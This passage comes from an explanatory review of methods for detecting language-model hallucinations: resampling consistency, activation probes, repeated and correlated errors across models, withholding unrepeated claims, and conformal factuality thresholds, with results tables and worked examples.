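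| Self-evaluation | The model's probability that its answer is false | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND | Internal activations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| CCS | Internal activations | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model's own token probabilities, matched or beat SelfCheckGPT on all four models without resamples. Because generating resamples takes most of the computation, this result is a serious practical objection to using them for short answers when token probabilities are available.

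The highest scores came from detectors that read internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. But CCS, which also reads activations, was not a good detector. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average score over all tasks was about 0.66 for each of three groups: detectors that used only text, those that also used probabilities, and those that used activations.

The SAPLMA classifier also has the advantage of being trained on answers already labelled true or false, whereas SelfCheckGPT, which relies on resampling, can produce a ranking without labelled answers. Li and colleagues set aside 60% of each data set to train SAPLMA. Someone using it to check a new kind of question would first have to collect such labels or accept that the classifier might transfer poorly.

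The detectors' scores differed greatly between tasks. When the models had to choose software tools and fill in their inputs, SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 and SelfCheckGPT with a classifier scored 0.60 to 0.68. When the models summarised news articles, no detector scored above 0.70.

Activation-based detectors can also mark individual words in a long answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained to find invented names, dates and citations reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. These answers are much closer to biographies than the short answers in most of OpenHalDet are. However, finding wrong names and dates is a narrower task than finding false claims, because a claim can also be false when it links real names incorrectly.

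Probes require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Running the text through a different open model is a poor substitute, at least for token probabilities. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA 30B to score the GPT-3 passages, its average token probabilities gave an AUPRC of 0.754, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.832 for GPT-3's own.

In very small models, correct answers can vary more across samples than wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 150 questions, giving 600 answers. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cherif suggests that the models repeated common misconceptions when they were wrong but phrased correct answers in varied ways. Cherif reversed the semantic entropy scores before comparing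 the methods. Asking the model to rate its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.688, and measuring agreement among five resamples gave 0.638.

The individual results in HalluScan are fragile because the numbers of correct and wrong answers are so unbalanced. On one set of questions, about 93% of the answers were wrong, so only around 14 out of 200 were correct. On another set, agreement among resamples achieved an AUROC of 0.932, but there were only five wrong answers to detect.

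The newest models in all these comparisons, including Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen3, came out in 2025. The scores may not apply to later models, which may make fewer errors and different kinds of errors.

### How the labels affect the scores

Most of these studies used language models to decide which claims or answers were false. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models they tested. To check its grading, they had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models, half of which Gemini had graded correct and half incorrect. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims, and agreement was no lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash's own claims. For sentences, they agreed on 82% to 85%.

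Even this much disagreement can lower an AUROC. Suppose that one in ten claims labelled false is really true, one in ten labelled true is really false, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. A perfect detector would then appear to have an AUROC of 0.90, and one with a real AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have 0.78. Published AUROCs may therefore fall short of 1 partly because some labels are wrong.

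Other labelling mistakes can make a detector look better than it is. If Wikipedia's article on Varnholt doesn't mention bees, a grader who relies on that article may label the true claim about them false. A detector that flags the claim because no resample repeats it would then get credit for a false alarm. Minor details are especially likely to be missing from both the article and the resamples, so this mistake favours resampling.

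Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding claims that the article could not settle. Bouchard and colleagues discarded subjective claims, but their grader would probably mark an objective claim as incorrect if the article omitted it. Checking whether two graders agree would not reveal this, because both read the same article.

Jiang and colleagues also used a third collection, Natural Questions, and noticed that their grader more often labelled true claims as false there. Counting scored only 0.67 to 0.75 on it, and closeness was no better overall. The less accurate labels may have contributed to the lower scores, but the questions also differed.

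Tests that need a reference article also favour well-known subjects. Manakul and colleagues took passages from the longest fifth of the articles in their source. Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each science and geography category, and Jiang and colleagues excluded PopQA subjects with articles under 1,500 characters. An obscure engineer like Varnholt would probably not appear in such a test. A model may guess more randomly about her, which would make false claims easier to find, but it may also recall true details less consistently, which would cause more false alarms. Results for well-known subjects can't show which effect is larger.

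### What the AUROC hides about unrepeated claims

The AUROC doesn't measure how likely an unrepeated claim is to be false, partly because it averages over every cut-off, including the one between claims that four resamples support and claims that all five support.

For example, two detectors each judge 300 false and 700 true claims with five resamples:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
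| False claims with support from 0, 1–4 and 5 resamples | 60%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 60%, 10% |
| True claims with support from 0, 1–4 and 5 resamples | 10%, 30%, 60% | 10%, 25%, 65% |
| AUROC, treating counts of 1–4 as tied | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Unrepeated claims that are false | 180 of 250 (72%) | 90 of 160 (56%) |

Detectors A and B have the same AUROC, but flagging unrepeated claims catches 60% of the false claims with detector A and only 30% with detector B. A flag from detector A is also much more likely to be correct.

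Bouchard and colleagues' filtering test gives a rough idea of how often poorly supported claims in real answers are false. When they kept only the better-supported half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share that were correct rose from 72% to about 90%. The discarded half must therefore have been about 54% correct and 46% false, so low support alone was far from proof that a claim was fabricated. That half also includes claims with some support, however, so the share of false claims among those with none could well be higher.

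Their search for the best cut-off also shows that a moderate AUROC can be of little help in a yes-or-no decision. For Llama 4 Maverick, they chose the cut-off with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted. Entailment reached an F1 of 0.84 on both data sets. Accepting every claim would have scored about 0.81 for biographies and 0.85 for science and geography, because most claims were true.

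An F1 score of this kind gives weight to keeping true claims, so it suits a user who would rather tolerate some errors than lose correct information. A newspaper's fact-checker might instead choose a stricter cut-off, accepting many false alarms to catch more errors. The same ranking can be useful to the fact-checker and nearly useless to the other user. When a cut-off tuned on one data set was applied to the other, the F1 of Bouchard and colleagues' entailment scores fell by at most 0.03. This is weak evidence that a stricter cut-off would transfer as well, because one that accepts nearly everything will transfer easily.

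## False claims that the model repeats

No cut-off on the support count can catch a false claim that every resample repeats. In the biography of the invented engineer Ilse Varnholt, every resample repeats both the false claim that she studied in Copenhagen and the true claim about her profession, so both have full support. If the model always names Copenhagen, drawing fifty more resamples will only make the false claim seem more reliable.

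### Why a model repeats an error

A model can learn a common misconception as thoroughly as a fact, because the misconception appears many times in the training data. The TruthfulQA question set targets such misconceptions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that most wrong answers to TruthfulQA stayed the same when the prompt changed, whereas wrong answers to the medical questions in Med-HALT often changed.

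A word in the question may also have a strong link to the wrong answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* gives the example of a question about whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. A model answered Clapton, possibly because its training data linked him more closely to the record label.

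Correlations in training data can lead a model to make up details about people who don't exist. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes models trained on data in which a person's surname predicted another attribute. The stronger this correlation was, the more often the models gave the matching attribute to people absent from the training data, and the worse hallucination detectors performed.

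A model that lacks an answer may fall back on a default guess, such as 1 January for every unknown birthday. In multiple-choice tests, the default can be a position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of 48 difficult science questions, then shuffled the options and repeated the test. The model's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, so some of its agreement with itself came from the option letters rather than the facts.

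Finally, a model may repeat a false claim because the sampling is not random enough. Suppose a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.7 and three other years 0.1 each. At temperature 1, five resamples all give the wrong year about 17% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong year's probability rises to 0.94, and all five resamples give it about 74% of the time. Training can have a similar effect. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that preference training, which tunes a model towards answers that people prefer, sharply reduced how much its answers to the same question varied. When all the answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong.

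### How common repeated errors are

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) counted repeated errors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write one token at a time. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Each model answered every question three times. A question counted as a hallucination if all three answers were wrong, and as a repeated error if at least two of the wrong answers matched each other.

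The table gives each model's range over three question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA). The AUROCs measure how well disagreement among the three answers separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Model | Repeated errors, share of hallucinations | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 0.48–0.52 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 0.34–0.51 | 0.80–0.88 |
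| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 0.48–0.54 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 0.40–0.55 | 0.84–0.93 |

Disagreement among answers detected repeated errors about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Scores can fall below 0.5 because questions counted as correct if at least one of their three answers was right, and some of these questions had more varied answers than the repeated errors.

The share of hallucinations that are repeated depends heavily on what counts as a match. The table matches answers by shared words. When Darshan and colleagues instead required two answers to entail each other, repeated errors fell to between 7% and 56% of hallucinations. Some repeated errors were not false claims. For example, when Llama was asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, it replied three times that there were several such cathedrals and it could not tell which one the question was about.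 Such repeated abstentions made up at most 2.2% of the hallucinations in a check of LLaDA and Dream, but the check did not cover Llama.

The gap between the two AUROC columns is also partly circular, as Darshan and colleagues point out. With three answers, an error counts as varying only if no two answers match, so by definition nearly every varying error gets the highest possible disagreement score. The original gap of 0.35 to 0.46 is therefore weak evidence on whether repeated errors are harder to detect by other means.

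To reduce this circularity, they kept the two groups of errors fixed and changed the detector. One new score compared the words of the whole responses, and the other compared their meanings using a separate language model. The gap shrank to 0.13–0.29 for words and 0.08–0.26 for meanings, but remained in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

These scores still measure variation among the same three responses. A stricter test used 18 responses from LLaDA to each of 50 questions per set, nine to classify the error and the other nine to score it. The gap in word scores was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA, but only 0.07 on PopQA. Another test used only the changes in LLaDA's confidence while it filled in a single answer, and the gap was 0.09 to 0.12. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

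### Larger models and other detectors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a repeated error only if all 15 others had the same meaning.

Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers to the same question, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

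They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they built one test set with only repeated errors and another with the same number of varying errors. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
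| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier reading activations, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifier reading activations, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The result for semantic entropy is circular because it measures agreement among samples, which also defines the repeated errors. The other four detectors don't use resampling, but they also did worse on repeated errors. The detector based on token probabilities did little better than guessing. The classifiers had the highest scores on repeated errors, but they need labelled answers and access to the model's activations.

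These results can explain why resampling might work less well on a more accurate model. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for repeated and varying errors, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a small model makes 100 repeated errors and 300 varying ones. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of about 0.78. If a larger model makes 100 of each, the overall AUROC falls to 0.67, although the detector is no worse at detecting either kind.

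Ding found high agreement on wrong answers in larger commercial models too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed for 77% of the question results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these results and in 52% of all results, so high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. In a smaller test, only 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers were wrong. GPQA Diamond questions are much harder than most claims in a biography, and Ding notes that a few may have faulty answer keys.

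### Rewording the question

An answer that stays the same across repeated samples may still differ when the question changes. A checker could ask where Varnholt trained as an engineer, or which city she moved to as a student, and see whether the answer is still Copenhagen.

Ganesh and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity in 16 open models using multiple-choice questions. Depending on the question set, they reordered the options or the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text. Individual answers changed even though accuracy hardly did. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but reordering the options changed Llama 2's answer at least once on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%.

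One question is about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer with the order of the options. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A test with only the original order would record the same error for both models.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors track consistency and not correctness. They tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three question sets. The difference in average score between correct and incorrect answers was statistically significant in 6 of the 12 combinations of detector and question set. The difference between answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed was significant in 11.

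The conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since the detectors tracked correctness in half the cases. On the question set Wiki-FACTOR, SelfCheckGPT's scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers, while the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers fell just short of significance. The test also compares only averages, so it could miss a detector that ranks individual answers well. But on TruthfulQA, where most errors persist, none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. This fits the rest of the evidence on repeated errors.

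In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. With about ten paraphrases per question, at least one variant produced the right answer for 62% of the errors, and none did for 36%. They call the errors that no variant corrected confabulations, which is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use the word for errors that vary at random.

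The 62% is an optimistic estimate of what rewording can do for a claim like the one about Copenhagen, because it covers all errors, including those that already vary between resamples, and counts cases where a different sampling setting was enough. For a typical question in this group, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A checker who took the most common answer would therefore usually still be wrong, although the disagreement between answers could warn them. Rewording can also expose some of the other 36%, because the wrong answers may differ between paraphrases.

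Adding the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" had a larger effect on the errors that no variant corrected. Their share fell from 36% to 4% because the model now expressed uncertainty about most of these questions in at least one variant. The model asserted a wrong answer to the remaining 4% under every condition. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of those errors.

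*When the Wrong Key Wins* describes a method that removes words instead of changing them. It finds the keyword that most influences the model's preference between two candidate answers, removes it and asks the question again. In the question about Clapton and Stewart, the keyword might be the record label. If a misleading link caused an error, the model often switches to the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword usually leaves the model without a clear preference. The method reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists for which the model had demonstrated knowledge of the relevant facts. It needs two candidate answers, but a claim in free text doesn't come with them.

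### Asking a second model

A second model has different training, so it may not share the first one's errors. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes SAC3, a method that both rewords the question and puts it to another model.

There is some evidence that a second model can help detect false claims that the first one repeats. Darshan and colleagues gave the same 600 questions to LLaDA and Dream. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. LLaDA repeated an error on 275 questions. Dream gave varied wrong answers on 181 of these and at least one right answer on another 27. On the other 67, Dream also repeated an error, though not always the same one as LLaDA.

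Dream's answers would therefore have cast doubt on about three quarters of LLaDA's repeated errors. They would also have cast doubt on some correct answers, because Dream gave no right answer to 25 of the 219 questions that LLaDA got right.

Tan and colleagues found even less overlap between Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model repeated one. But this figure includes an error only if the Llama model also gave it in every sample, so a checker who asks that model once could get the same wrong answer more than 9.6% of the time.

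Multiple-choice tests suggest much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, which offers more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models from different companies.

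These percentages are consistent with the 9.6% because they exclude every question that the second model answers correctly. Suppose a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those. It then repeats only 30% of the first model's errors. Questions without options also allow many more wrong answers, so two models are less likely to agree on one by chance.

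Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, adjusting for models' preference for some answer letters over others. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), against an expected 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which was not statistically significant. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that errors also overlap between companies in newer models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Predicting events is a different task from recalling facts, though.

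The most direct measurement for a checker comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge the same claims as true or false. The share of false claims that two models both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%, so the second model fails to catch 44% of the first one's errors instead of 20%.

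In the experiments, two models' text answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, after adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. Classifiers that read the models' activations lowered this to 9.1%. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers, so the reduction came from greater accuracy.

Choosing a second model from a different family helped little. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues attribute about half of the shared errors to correlation and the rest to how accurate each model is. For a checker, the second model's accuracy may therefore matter more than its family.

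They also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the truth. The checker asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one produce no contradiction. On three question sets, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, and contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%. Half the statements in these tests were false, so the percentages would be lower for a text with fewer errors.

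### Reading activations and gradients

A second model can help detect false claims without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. They combined its score with the score from a classifier that uses the first model's activations. This takes one pass through the second model, whereas comparing sampled answers can take 10 to 20 extra generations.

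The average AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the classifiers were trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the question sets differed. AUROC on varying errors also rose, by about 0.03.

Much of the improvement may come from using a better model rather than from combining two models' activations. Qwen2.5 7B's own activations detected its repeated errors on the science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Activations from Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen2.5 7B's. Those from Qwen2.5 72B, which is in the same family as the tested model, gave 0.869. This agrees with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that the second model's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different family. But adding even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC by about 0.02, so combining activations does seem to help somewhat.

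The first model may also contain evidence that its activations alone don't reveal. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of its answer. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measure how much the gradient changes. They hypothesise that it changes more for an error memorised from a few examples than for a fact learned from many contexts.

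Liew and colleagues tested two Llama models on questions for which five samples largely agreed. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, and the gradient method had 0.70 to 0.78. The gradient method's advantage ranged from 0.14 or more on one question set to only 0.01 for one model on TriviaQA. The method needs access to the model's parameters, which users of commercial models rarely have. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag true facts that were rare in the training data, because a model may have memorised those from a few examples too. The method could therefore flag a true detail from a single obituary as a repeated error, even if the detail passed every resampling test.

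## What is gained and lost by withholding unrepeated claims

Deleting every claim that the resamples don't repeat would remove the false 1974 prize from the biography of the invented engineer Ilse Varnholt, but it would also remove the true detail that she kept bees. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many true claims are lost with each false one, and on how much harm an error would do.

### Why true claims go unrepeated

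Some true claims are obscure. Models often fail to use facts they have seen only once in training, so such a fact may appear in only a few of many biographies. Other true claims, like the one about the bees, are details that a short biography often leaves out.

Many questions also have several right answers. Katherine Ryan, the performer in the example from Bouchard and colleagues, has five professions. If each answer named only one of them at random, all five resamples would leave out "actress" about a third of the time. A checker would then flag a true claim even though no answer contained a mistake. If each answer named three professions, this would happen 1% of the time.

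A filter keeps the claims that the model makes nearly every time, which are probably the best-known facts about the subject. Removing even a few other claims can therefore make the answer much less useful, because the reader may have wanted an unusual detail.

### Answering every question twice

Short questions with one right answer avoid most of these problems, so they are a favourable test for withholding. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer was kept, and if not, it was replaced with "I don't know".

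The shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores, which don't list them separately. A model's score is its share of right answers when errors carry no penalty, and that share minus its share of wrong answers when the penalty is 1. On single answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 without the penalty and 0.43 with it, so it got 71% right and 28% wrong. With the consistency check, it scored 0.61 and 0.52, so it got 61% right and 9% wrong.

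| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check | Net share of questions withheld | Wrong answers among those withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 37% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 45% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 13% | 77% |

These are net figures because the single-answer results average both attempts. The paper's chart also shows fewer right and fewer wrong answers for all four models. Rounding in the published scores matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, where the last figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 83%.

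Disagreement between two answers clearly helped identify wrong ones. The check removed nearly two wrong answers for every right one, whereas withholding Gemini's answers at random would have removed about two and a half right answers for every wrong one.

The check caught about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third of Claude's. Claude had declined about a third of the questions on single attempts, so it may have left out many of its least certain guesses before the check. Wrong answers remained on 9% to 20% of the questions. Most of these are probably repeated errors, because the model had rated its second answer consistent with the first.

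### Why accuracy scores discourage withholding

The check lowered accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, for all four models. Under this measure, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the check could only lower the score, by withholding answers that were right. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its ten-point scale may still favour guessing, because an abstention could count as unhelpful and score 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors scores 5 or 6.

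A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs L points, the score is

right answers − L × wrong answers

Withholding raises the score when L exceeds the number of right answers lost per wrong answer removed. That number is about 0.53 (10/19) for Gemini, 0.41 for Grok, 0.30 for Claude and 0.23 for GPT-5. The check is therefore worthwhile with any of these four models for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least 0.53 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

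Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, L, in the prompt, because a model can't take account of a penalty that only the grader knows. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. The table shows scores at a penalty of 1, with and without each measure.

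| Model | Neither measure | Two answers | Stated penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Grok and Claude, stating the penalty helped about as much as comparing two answers, without requiring a second answer. Gemini and GPT-5 gained more from the comparison. Using both methods gave every model its highest score.

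Kalai and colleagues also report that the two-answer method improved accuracy by 1 or 2 points when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. They argue that open rubrics would therefore encourage developers to adopt it. This result is not evidence for withholding, because at zero penalty the instructions told the models always to guess, and the second step chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

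At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the two-answer check, so a model that always abstained would have done better. Two matching answers may not be enough evidence when errors are penalized this heavily. With the standard prompt and the check, Gemini was right 61% of the time and wrong 9% of the time, which would score about −0.2 at a penalty of 9.

The number of correct answers lost by withholding also depends on how much the model knows. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions with the standard prompt, but on only 1.5% when the prompt told it to guess. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. Only about 9% of the additional guesses were right, so abstaining had lost it few correct answers. A model that knew more of the answers would lose more correct answers by abstaining as often.

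Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties have a practical limit, because users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be. A developer who withholds answers on users' behalf has to guess how much an error would harm those users.

### Removing claims from a long answer

In a long answer, a checker can remove the doubtful claims and have a language model rewrite the rest as continuous text. Bouchard and colleagues tested this with thresholds that removed between 10% and 90% of the claims. Removing the less-supported half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%, although about 54% of the removed claims were true. At these rates, a biography with 24 claims starts with about 17 true and 7 false. Filtering removes six or seven of the true claims and five or six of the false ones, leaving about 11 true claims and 1 false one.

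This trade-off is worse than in the two-answer trial, where most of the withheld answers were wrong. One reason is that a biography can leave out a true claim without contradicting it. Another is that half of the claims are removed when only 28% are false, so even a perfect ranking would lose many true ones. A lower threshold would remove fewer true claims but leave more errors.

Jiang and colleagues recover some of the lost content by pooling the claims from five GPT-3.5 answers, keeping those that score above a threshold, and combining them into one text. If four resamples mention that Varnholt designed a particular bridge, the new text can include the bridge even though the original biography left it out. The method would still drop the claim about the bees, because only one answer contains it.

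One test of withholding unrepeated claims used 180 biography subjects and measured both the number of true claims in the output and the share of claims that were true. The filtered texts were up to 18% more factual than ordinary answers with the same number of claims. Pooling claims from several answers worked better than filtering one answer for producing long texts, but filtering one answer reached a higher peak accuracy. A pool contains more true claims, but also the made-up claims from every answer.

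The ranking method also affects how many true claims are kept. When 95% of the claims in the output had to be true, ranking by closeness in the claim-answer graph kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative. At a strict threshold, even a modest improvement in ranking can keep many more true claims. However, the 70% gain comes from one older model, and closeness had almost no advantage in Bouchard and colleagues' tests of later models.

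### Thresholds with a guarantee

These experiments show the average effect of a threshold but don't tell a user which one to choose. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold from labelled examples so that a chosen share of answers will contain no false claims. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning a model's scores into guarantees. The procedure has four steps:

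1. Label every claim in n answers as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the score of its best-supported false claim. A threshold above this score would remove all the false claims from that answer.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of answers that may still contain an error.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this value.

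Suppose a checker has labelled nine biographies, and the best-supported false claims in each have support shares of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.97. If one biography in five is allowed to contain an error, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8, or 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.60.

The guarantee follows from ranking all ten biographies by the score of each one's best-supported false claim. If the new biography comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being in the first eight, in which case the threshold removes all its false claims.

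With a threshold of 0.60, Varnholt's biography would contain only the claims that she was a civil engineer from Odense and studied in Copenhagen. The claim about Copenhagen is false, but it survives because every resample repeats it. This biography is among the 20% that the guarantee allows to contain an error.

Stricter targets soon remove much more text. For a 90% target, the threshold in this example is 0.97, which might remove every claim about Varnholt. For a 95% target, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the checker can meet the guarantee only by deleting everything. The checker needs at least 19 labelled answers to keep any text at a 95% target.

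The guarantee also holds only on average, across questions and possible sets of labelled answers. It does not give the probability that a particular claim is true, and it can fail for answers about obscure people while holding for answers about people in general. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

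In one test on biographies written by GPT-4, each claim was scored by its support in five resamples, with ties broken by the model's stated confidence. About a quarter of the original biographies had no false or unverifiable claims. Removing low-scoring claims raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For example, the filtered biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept his years of birth and death and described him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, but left out his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian.

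Fewer claims had to be removed where the original answers were better. On questions typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points, from around 75%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% produced a similar gain.

*Conformal Policy Control* describes a later extension by Cherian and colleagues that makes the guarantee hold within subgroups of prompts, such as those on one topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also covers groups, and it shows that a rule can satisfy the guarantee and still keep too few claims to be useful.

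*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how large this problem can be with a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model searched for passages, answered 60 questions from each of three sets, and judged whether the evidence supported each of its claims. The table gives the results for a 95% target.

| Question set | Questions that kept any answer | Claims kept | Remaining answers with every claim supported |
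|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

An empty answer counts as fully supported under the guarantee because it contains no unsupported claims. On Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs counted as fully supported after filtering, but 83% of all outputs were empty. Filtering reduced the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 35% to 2%, but it also reduced the share of questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%.

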